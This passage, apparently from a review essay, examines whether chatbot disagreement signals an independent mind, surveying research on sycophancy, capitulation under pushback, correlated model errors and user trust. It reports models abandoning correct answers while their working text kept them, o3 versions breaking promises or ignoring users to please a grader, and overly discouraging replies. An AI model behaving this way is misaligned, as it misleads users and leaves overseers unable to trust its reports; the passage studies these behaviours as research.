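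People who know how their companion works can still see choices in what it does. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding features such as external memory and timers that wake the model when nobody has written to it. Six had no previous programming experience. One woman had mentioned to her companion that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, it looked up the school's website, which moved her. She said that a program had woken him, but that he had chosen for himself what to do next.

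Her distinction matches how such systems work. Feng and colleagues also inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions, task assistants and components for building them. In one companion called pulse, a timer starts the model and prompts it to choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. The code sets when the model runs, and the model's output determines what happens next. So nobody scripted the visit to the school's website. But this doesn't show that the model had a wish, since the woman's own remark about the school, stored in its memory, made that visit much more likely.

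The code can also make a chatbot's default behavior look like a desire. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat prompts the model after a period of silence and sends whatever it writes to the user's phone, unless the model produces a set phrase that means "do nothing". A user who receives "I was thinking of you" can't see that the add-on sends a message by default.

In the clearest case of pushback in these interviews, one woman's companion told her that the system prompt she had written was too controlling, as if she were writing an instruction manual for him, and she deleted much of it. Objecting to its own instructions is about as far as an assistant can depart from its role. Yet she had already discussed autonomy with the companion and had seen how other users treated theirs, so the objection may have reflected an interest she brought to the conversation. Behavioural confirmation can produce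 disagreement as well as warmth if the user hopes for disagreement.

A chatbot can also seem independent without disagreeing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Social Life Spaces*, had 24 people talk to an AI chef. Those who could watch the chef walk around a virtual town and chat with other characters rated it 6.56 out of 7 as an equal, while those whose chef had no life outside the conversation rated it 5.06. With only eight people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

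### When a refusal points to the company

A refusal can also make a chatbot seem less like a separate mind. One of Day's users asked it for a detailed role-play, and it declined. The user liked this because "it reminds you it's an AI with rules". The researchers did not know whether such refusals came from Anthropic's training or another safeguard.

Kelley argued that people decide what caused an action by considering whether others would have acted the same way. If every chatbot refuses the same request in nearly the same words, the user learns little about any one of them from the refusal and will reasonably attribute it to a rule. Kelley's idea of discounting leads to the same conclusion, since a well-known company policy is an obvious alternative cause.

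The companion users in Lee and colleagues' study also blamed the company, OpenAI, for refusals, but they believed their companions would otherwise have said something else. They described companions that developers had "censored" or "lobotomized", and one person wrote that the safety rules "refus[ed] to let him speak". Users who blame the company may therefore see no mind in the chatbot or a mind that the company has silenced.

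This lets devoted users treat an objection as the companion's own opinion if it fits his character, and as the company's interference if it doesn't. The Replika user who blamed a violent scene on programming sorted her companion's messages in much the same way.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people in the forum felt they had lost their partner, but one survey respondent was pleased that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

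### Four kinds of pushback

These explanations make different predictions depending on how a chatbot pushes back. The table shows these predictions for a user who wants help with a plan for a new shop.

| Pushback | Does it depart from an assistant's role? | Is it surprising? | Is it bad news? | Does the wording claim a will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction: "The town has 900 people, not 9,000." | Hardly | Somewhat | Sometimes | No |
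| Refusal on principle: "I won't write fake reviews." | Yes | Only until the user knows the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Stated preference: "I'd rather work on the budget." | Yes, strongly | Usually | Slightly | Yes |
| Persistence under pressure: "I still don't think it will work." | Yes, increasingly | Less each time | Yes | Often |

A factual correction should suggest thinking more than independent will. Accuracy is part of an assistant's job, and the user can look up the town's population. But a correction may still be the most useful pushback of the four, because it can give the user new information. So the strength of will a reply seems to show is a poor guide to how much independent judgment it contains.

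The explanations differ most on refusals on principle. If the idea of roles is right, a refusal should make the chatbot seem to have values, at least when the user expected it to do whatever they asked. But a refusal in stock wording should lose this effect once the user has seen it a few times. A refusal that deals with the details of the request, for example by pointing out that the shop's neighbours would recognize the invented customers, should seem more like the chatbot's own.

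A stated preference should suggest a will most strongly, because neither the task nor the facts require one. It is also the most likely to seem fake. Several of Day's users disliked its claims to have made coffee or eaten lunch, and one said that such lies, which were supposed to make the conversation more immersive, made it less so. A preference about the conversation, such as being more curious about something else, may be easier to accept than one that requires a body.

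A chatbot that stands its ground probably seems more independent if it also answers the user's argument. When a user objects, "You're wrong, people will drive here from the city," the chatbot might stand by its verdict and point out that the nearest city has three similar shops. Both resisting the pressure and responding to the argument should make it seem to have a view of its own. If it repeats its first answer word for word, it has resisted just as much but will probably seem scripted.

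These predictions also depend on what users expect. An objection stands out when a chatbot usually agrees, but if developers make objections routine, users may come to see them as part of the service, like a spellchecker's red underlining.

### An experiment that would test the link

None of these studies varied only whether a chatbot agreed with the user, so the claim that disagreement makes it seem to have a will is mostly an inference from related findings about people, gadgets and robots. Interviews with users, who were often fond of their chatbots, also support the claim.

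Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write a short plan and predict how good an expert would think it was. A chatbot would then judge the plan better than they predicted, worse, or about the same. This would separate the effect of disagreement from that of bad news, since a better verdict also contradicts the user. All three verdicts would need to be equally long and equally detailed about the plan, because attentive replies already make a chatbot seem more competent.

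The researchers could also tell half the participants that the chatbot's job was to encourage people and the other half that its job was to find fault. In each group, half would read the verdict in the first person ("I don't think this will work") and half would read an impersonal version ("This plan is unlikely to work"). Everyone would then rate the chatbot's thinking, will and feeling separately, and say how much the verdict came from the chatbot, its developers, its instructions or what they themselves had written.

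If stepping out of a role matters most, a chatbot in the role of fault-finder should seem to have more of a will when it praises the plan than when it criticizes it. If bad news matters more, the chatbot should seem to have more of a will when it criticizes the plan, in both roles. If surprise matters most, a verdict far from the user's prediction should make the chatbot seem to have a will, whether the verdict is better or worse than predicted. If the effect comes mainly from wording, using "I" should raise the ratings even when the chatbot agrees.

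The study would have to be large, because it would test whether several effects depend on one another, and such dependence is hard to detect even with hundreds of participants. It could include a second round in which participants argue with the verdict and the chatbot gives in, repeats itself, or defends its position with a new reason.

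## How independent is a model's disagreement in fact?

A user may take "I don't think this will work" as the chatbot's own judgment, an expression of its will, or a sign that it feels something about the plan. Researchers have collected the most evidence on judgment, much of it from tests in which a user argues back.

### How training produces agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It makes a model's verdict depend on the user's view, so the verdict can't be an independent check on that view. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

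By then researchers had a likely explanation. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied data in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this preference can pass into a model. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would choose and to give each reply a score, *s*. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In an idealized version of this training,

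new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(β*s*)

where β is how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreement scores one point higher than correction and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 76% of the time. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 3% with β at 1, so the training does most harm where the model was unsure.

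The same training makes the model less sycophantic if correcting the user scores higher than agreeing. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user was wrong and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

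Training on people's approval doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage. After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

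Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy start at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and leaned further if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions with further training gave up correct answers more often after such a reply, starting at the stage where models learn to imitate example responses.

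The two teams got different results for the earliest models, which often gave in when Yang and colleagues challenged them. This may be because Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to detailed justifications and citations, while the user in Yao and colleagues' test only expressed doubt.

A model can also learn to tailor its behavior to whatever scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. One copy's documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and the other's described it as rewarding honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

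The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. If developers reward frank criticism, a model like this might criticize a business plan because criticism scores well, and the user would take it for candour. However, the experiments used coding and alignment tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat.

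### How often models abandon a correct answer

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in a 2023 test by Laban and colleagues, asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues put newer commercial models under much more pressure. They asked 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, and had another language model play a user who insisted on the assumption for up to 25 turns. A model "gave in" if it stated the false assumption as fact.

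| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

For each model, these figures include two to eight questions on which it did not give the correct position even at the start. The simulated user could never concede and had to find a new argument each time, which few real people would do for 25 turns. But the five-turn figures are still high enough to matter for a user who refuses to accept bad news.

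In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In the working text it generated before that reply, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, which it left out of the reply. Among the models whose working text Tang and colleagues could read, that text still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed. A model can therefore reach an independent judgment without giving it to the user.

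Models do much better on some other measures. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But the audit measured unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a good score doesn't show that a model will keep its position in an argument.

Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, because the first answer may have been wrong. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models on arithmetic, where they could check who was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged, and when it did, its final answer was right at least 85% of the time under most of the polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned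 correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only how often the models changed their answers would miss this difference.

Whether pushback helps also depends on the model's size and how much it can write before it answers again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. When the model could write only about a paragraph, its accuracy fell slightly. When it could write about ten times as much, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones. It had started with 66 right answers in every 100, so it gained about 15 and lost about 9. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a challenge was 3.9 times as likely to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but that the two rates were about equal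 in models with 7 to 8 billion.

The user's wording can greatly affect how often a model changes its verdict. Huang and Zhang also asked eleven models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories. GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by less than 5 when the user only questioned the verdict mildly. The models that changed most in response to an opinion generally weren't the ones that changed most in response to a question. A user who types "I think the plan is fine" is therefore testing something different from one who types "Are you sure?"

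### What an objection is worth

An objection is useful evidence if the model objects more often to flawed plans than to sound ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 business plans have a serious flaw, and a model objects to 60% of the flawed plans, which is 18, and 20% of the sound ones, which is 14. Of its 32 objections, 18 are correct, so a plan it objects to has a 56% chance of being flawed, compared with 30% for all the plans.

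Now suppose the user tells the model to "be critical", and it objects to 90% of the flawed plans and 80% of the sound ones. It then objects to 27 flawed plans and 56 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 33%. The user learns almost nothing from the objection, even though it may be worded as firmly as before.

The table adds an invented sycophantic model that rarely objects to anything.

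| Model | Objects to flawed plans | Objects to sound plans | Chance of a flaw if it objects | Chance of a flaw if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Told to "be critical" | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Sycophantic | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

The critical model's approval is exactly as informative as the ordinary model's, but the user will get it for only 17 plans in 100 instead of 68. The sycophantic model's praise is very weak evidence about a plan and its objection is strong evidence, but only if the user seems to want praise. If the user has said they are worried about the plan, a sycophantic model may object just to agree with them, and its objection then gives them no further reason to doubt the plan.

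Models have done far better than these invented ones on at least one real test. *RPCBench* (2026) compares eleven models' replies to 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, with one request in each pair resting on a faulty premise. The models identified 49% of the faulty premises and wrongly criticized only 0.55% of the sound requests. If they did as well on business plans, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 97%. They probably would not do as well, because the researchers planted a definite fault in each faulty request, whereas even experts can disagree about whether a business plan is flawed.

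A model can also become more willing to object without getting better at finding flaws. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes models that checked recommendations, some of which came with a record of the steps behind them. One Qwen model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no record and 96% when it had the most detailed record, which included a flawed check. Its ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones did not collapse. Two Opus models changed much less. An instruction to be critical could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test one.

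Training against sycophancy carries the same risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

### Why five models are not five opinions

A user who doubts one chatbot's objection can ask several others. This helps less than it seems to if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* opinions are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If the error of a single opinion has variance σ², the variance of their average is

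σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* fully independent opinions, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

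In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from seven families, judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model.

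The correlation was even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so by the same formula the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to about two or two and a half. Judging a business plan is more like forecasting than like sentence logic, because it also involves guessing what will happen.

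*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

The user can also add to the correlation. If they paste the same optimistic sales forecast into five chatbots, all five may accept it, and their agreement then partly reflects the user's error. Asking one person who knows the local market could easily be more useful than asking a sixth chatbot.

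### Does the model have a will of its own?

A chatbot's objection can be accurate without expressing a lasting preference, since different instructions might have led the chatbot to praise the same idea. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) proposes that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the character says "I don't think this will work", much as an actor playing a doctor can deliver a diagnosis without having a medical opinion. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has opinions outside the role, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything similar.

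In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest why most chatbots nevertheless behave like one fairly consistent character. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many kinds of character from human writing, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a user is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, although they are uncertain how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains. According to a research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, training ties models "only loosely" to their usual character.

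Other findings suggest that models have stable dispositions. For most of Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a model gave the same verdict every time it was asked. For the less clear-cut stories, the researchers sometimes replayed a conversation in which the model had given its less common verdict. When the user then disagreed, nine out of ten models became 33 to 77 percentage points more likely to return to their usual verdict. The models' apparent concessions to the user were therefore mostly returns to their usual verdicts.

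Instructions don't always change a disposition either. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and it still abandoned 7.3% of its correct answers when challenged, compared with 7.9% without the instruction.

Models also sometimes act against what users ask. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number. The model could see that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it disregarded the request. Its resistance to the user looks more like obedience to the grader than a will of its own.

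Taking what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. Dennett argued that if this works reliably, there is good reason to call the thing an agent. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does best to assume that it wants to win, because they can't work through its calculations. Critics reply that a useful way of predicting a machine may not describe anything real inside it. But even on Dennett's view, the user has to identify the right goal.

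Assuming that the late version of o3 wants to do what the grader rewards predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it wants to keep its promises. Assuming that GPT-5 mini has a firm moral opinion predicts its behaviour fairly well when a user mildly questions its verdict, but badly when the user states the opposite view. A user could therefore be right to treat a chatbot as an agent and still be wrong about what it is trying to do.

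The user with the business plan could test the objection by starting a new conversation, saying that a competitor wrote the plan, and asking for both its strengths and its weaknesses. If the chatbot raises the same objection each time, the objection probably comes from a stable disposition of the model rather than from the user's wording. That disposition is a will only in a limited sense, since the developers can change it in the next version.

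### Does the model feel anything?

Pushback is weak evidence about whether a model has feelings. It would be good evidence only if a model with feelings were much more likely to object than one without them, and there is little reason to think so. Human writing is full of people who object, hesitate and get annoyed, so a model that learned from it could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* notes that AI assistants express distress when users badger them to behave unethically, and that Claude once told staff it would bring them snacks while wearing a blazer and tie. The claim about the snacks was plainly false, so a chatbot's description of itself can't be taken at face value.

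A lack of pushback is equally weak evidence that a model feels nothing. Developers can train a model to be agreeable or to deny having feelings, and either could hide any feelings the model might have.

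## When does the impression lead people to trust a model too much or too little?

The user with the business plan can't tell from the chatbot's "I don't think this will work" whether the objection reflects a stable disposition, let alone a feeling, but still has to decide whether to change the plan. Deciding well requires calibrated trust, which means relying on a source when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

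### Telling good objections from bad ones

Suppose a model objects to 100 of a user's decisions and is right about 70 of them. The user ends up right by accepting a correct objection or rejecting a wrong one.

| What the user does | Gives in to good objections (of 70) | Gives in to bad objections (of 30) | Ends up right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives in | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Gives in to 70 at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
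| Always gives in | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Gives in to 70 after checking | 60 | 10 | 80 |

The user who picks at random gives in 70 times, exactly as often as the model is right, but would do better by always giving in. The user who checks also gives in 70 times and ends up right 80 times. So even a user whose overall level of trust matches the model's accuracy still has to tell good objections from bad ones.

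In a 2024 quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people could not tell correct objections from incorrect ones. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate as their own answers. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed (62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after). An objection was right only about half the time, so participants could have improved only by recognizing the correct ones, and a country's name alone gave them almost no basis for doing so.

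Studies also differ in what they mean by trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. One can change without the other. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes radiologists who rated advice lower when it carried an AI label but relied on it just as much. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be a poor measure of whether people gave in.

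### What happens without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people learn to rely on a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that people did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence.

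The table shows how many of the 203 people who talked to the model gave up their correct answer in that last conversation.

| The model's record so far | Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | Participants never saw the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who got feedback became much warier of a model that had misled them. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, not a significant difference). Someone planning a shop is closer to having no feedback, because the shop may take years to succeed or fail, and even then the owner won't know how much the chatbot's advice contributed.

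Jones and colleagues found that trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting. People who noticed that a model was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making errors or misleading them on purpose.

They did show some discernment, however. In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, people without feedback gave in to 81% of the model's correct objections and 48% of its incorrect ones. Participants who saw only a one-line hint were no more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones, so the discussion seems to have exposed some weak arguments. But someone who gave in at those rates to the invented model in the first table would be right about 72 times in 100, hardly better than always giving in.

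In the fourth experiment, participants had either a human advisor or GPT-5. They ended up with the advisor's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a person. Of those advised by GPT-5, 94% identified it as an AI, so they didn't have to mistake it for a human to find it convincing.

### Agreement as a second opinion

Suppose a model tells the user that a town has 900 people, not 9,000, and an hour later calls the planned prices sensible. Because the correction made the model look honest, the user may assume it would also have objected to bad prices, and so treat its approval as a second opinion.

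This reasoning works only if a model that corrects one kind of mistake also speaks up about others. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that it often doesn't. They compared an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement and two sycophantic versions. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right one 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of the other two 8.7%.

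But all the versions tended to give more positive feedback when users said they liked a piece of work. This happened in 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties for the objective version, 95% for the ordinary version and 90% for the most sycophantic one. A model's firmness about facts is evidently a poor guide to whether its praise is honest.

Other studies support parts of this explanation for excess trust. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, some participants talked with a model that was right in four conversations, including two in which it contradicted them. It then argued for a false answer to a question they were unsure about, and 96% accepted it. The model's record of being right, including when it disagreed with them, made its false claim more convincing.

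*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people followed AI advice more when they could see that two AI assessments of the same case agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions, although the disagreement could have warned them of errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* adds that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Neither these studies nor Jones and colleagues' compared praise from a model that had objected earlier with the same praise from one that never had, so the effect of earlier objections on trust in later praise remains untested.

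### Agreeable and warm chatbots

Users trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, despite its accuracy. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. The objective version averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and people found it less respectful than any other version. They trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable.

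The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. They also could not see how accurate it was, which the researchers measured in a separate test. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. People may prefer an agreeable assistant without doing measurably worse work with it, at least on a short email.

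In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice generally leads people astray. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the discussion brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and slightly improved accuracy (by 0.12) on tasks with a right answer.

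Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people's choices further apart. It didn't, probably because it gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. A version told to be more sycophantic left choices about as far apart as they were with no chatbot, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

Friendliness can mislead people even when the information stays the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. A warm version gave the same answers as a neutral one but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" People could check the answers elsewhere, but they accepted wrong answers more often from the warm version than from the neutral one.

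*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. In one part of the study, 58 people talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that showed low, medium or high levels of each. Compared with low warmth, high warmth raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of trust by 0.60. Trust rose by 2.31 points between low and high competence, but competence had no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

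The traits that make a chatbot seem human are therefore mostly different from those that make people trust it. The 0.60 points from warmth are more worrying, since a friendlier tone doesn't make an answer more accurate. However, Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings and did not test whether people acted on what the chatbot told them.

### Trusting an opponent less

A user can also trust a model too little and dismiss correct objections. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot opposed whatever the student argued, one supported it, and one gave arguments for both sides.

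| Chatbot | Trust (out of 7) | Students who changed their stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 5.17 | 33% |

Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, but those who argued with it were the most likely to change their position, significantly more so than those with the balanced chatbot, and many praised its reasoning. Low trust evidently didn't stop its arguments from having an effect. People who distrust a source may well reject what it gets right, but the experiment can't show whether anyone dismissed a correct objection, because the topic has no right answer.

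Some of the distrust was reasonable, because a chatbot that always objects gives no more information than one that always agrees. This chatbot opposed everything, so it switched sides when a student came round to its view. One student found it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Three others found it pushy or rigid. A chatbot that objected only when it found a fault might lose less trust, but Song and colleagues didn't test one.

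The evidence that people underuse good advice is more direct, though it isn't specifically about objections. Some of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. If this holds for business plans, people who overrate their plans, and so most need objections, may be the least likely to accept them.

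### Persuasion

Models influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters in two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, cited by Jones and colleagues.

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the last conversation moved people's confidence towards the model's answer by 33 points on average, whereas comparable experiments tend to move people's agreement by around 10 percentage points. The effect may have been so large partly because people had felt unsure about the question they discussed in that conversation.

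None of these results shows that people changed their minds because they saw a mind in the chatbot. A model can supply more arguments than a person. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the model's messages were about four times as long as human advisors' messages. Flattery may also help, since it was the tactic most strongly associated with success in their experiments.

A change of mind is not always a sign of too much trust. In the fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the share of people's answers that agreed with the AI rose from 63% to 80%. The AI was always right in this task, so people who came to agree with it were learning something. On matters of opinion, agreement rose from 50% to 65%, and it is much harder to say whether people trusted the AI too much.

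### Trust in goodwill

Trusting a source to be accurate is different from trusting it to mean well. A financial advisor may understand the market well and still recommend whatever pays the highest commission. When Daniel tells a chatbot he is worried about his job, he may care more about whether it is on his side than about whether it knows the job market.

Sycophancy can raise both kinds of trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and in its morals and integrity. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. People may take a chatbot's agreement as evidence of good character, as Daniel took Ruth's warm emails.

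*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared some of their chats and gave interviews. Their trust grew as the replies became more personal and familiar, and because they felt in control of the conversation. Most also had fewer social and privacy worries about confiding in AI than in other people. Volpato and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' personal, positive language also seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

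Daniel may be right that a chatbot won't gossip about him at work. But whether his secret stays private depends on how the company stores and uses conversations, and he can't judge that from a kind reply. Kadambi and colleagues warn that people may tell more to an AI they think of as a friend, even though the information goes to the company that runs it.

People who trust a chatbot's goodwill can come to depend on it for comfort. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posters described using companion chatbots for comfort and to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described becoming dependent on the chatbots, neglecting school and friends, and feeling distressed when a company changed the model or the service went down.

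Namvarpour and colleagues found that some users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew their companion was artificial. This fits the interviews with Replika users, many of whom were devoted to their chatbots while doubting that the chatbots had feelings. Namvarpour and colleagues searched specifically for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so their results can't show how common these problems are.

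Emotional reliance on a chatbot may also be harder to correct than reliance on it for facts, because users can't check whether a companion cares the way they can look up a town's population. They also get little pushback. Volpato and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which its model Claude rarely challenged people who wanted emotional support, except for safety reasons such as discouraging self-harm.

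### Does seeing a mind lead to misplaced trust?

People might trust a model too much because they see a mind in it. Or the model's fluent answers and good record might cause both the trust and the impression of a mind. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to hold fluency and accuracy constant and check whether people who see more of a mind in the model still rely on it more.

Colombatto and colleagues' quiz comes closest to testing whether seeing a mind in a chatbot leads people to trust it too much or too little. Every piece of advice was the name of a country, so no participant got more fluent advice than another, and the accuracy of the advice was unrelated to how much mind people saw in ChatGPT. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while people who rated its capacity to feel higher took it slightly less often. The study found strong evidence that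 people who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more often (the correlation was −0.10).

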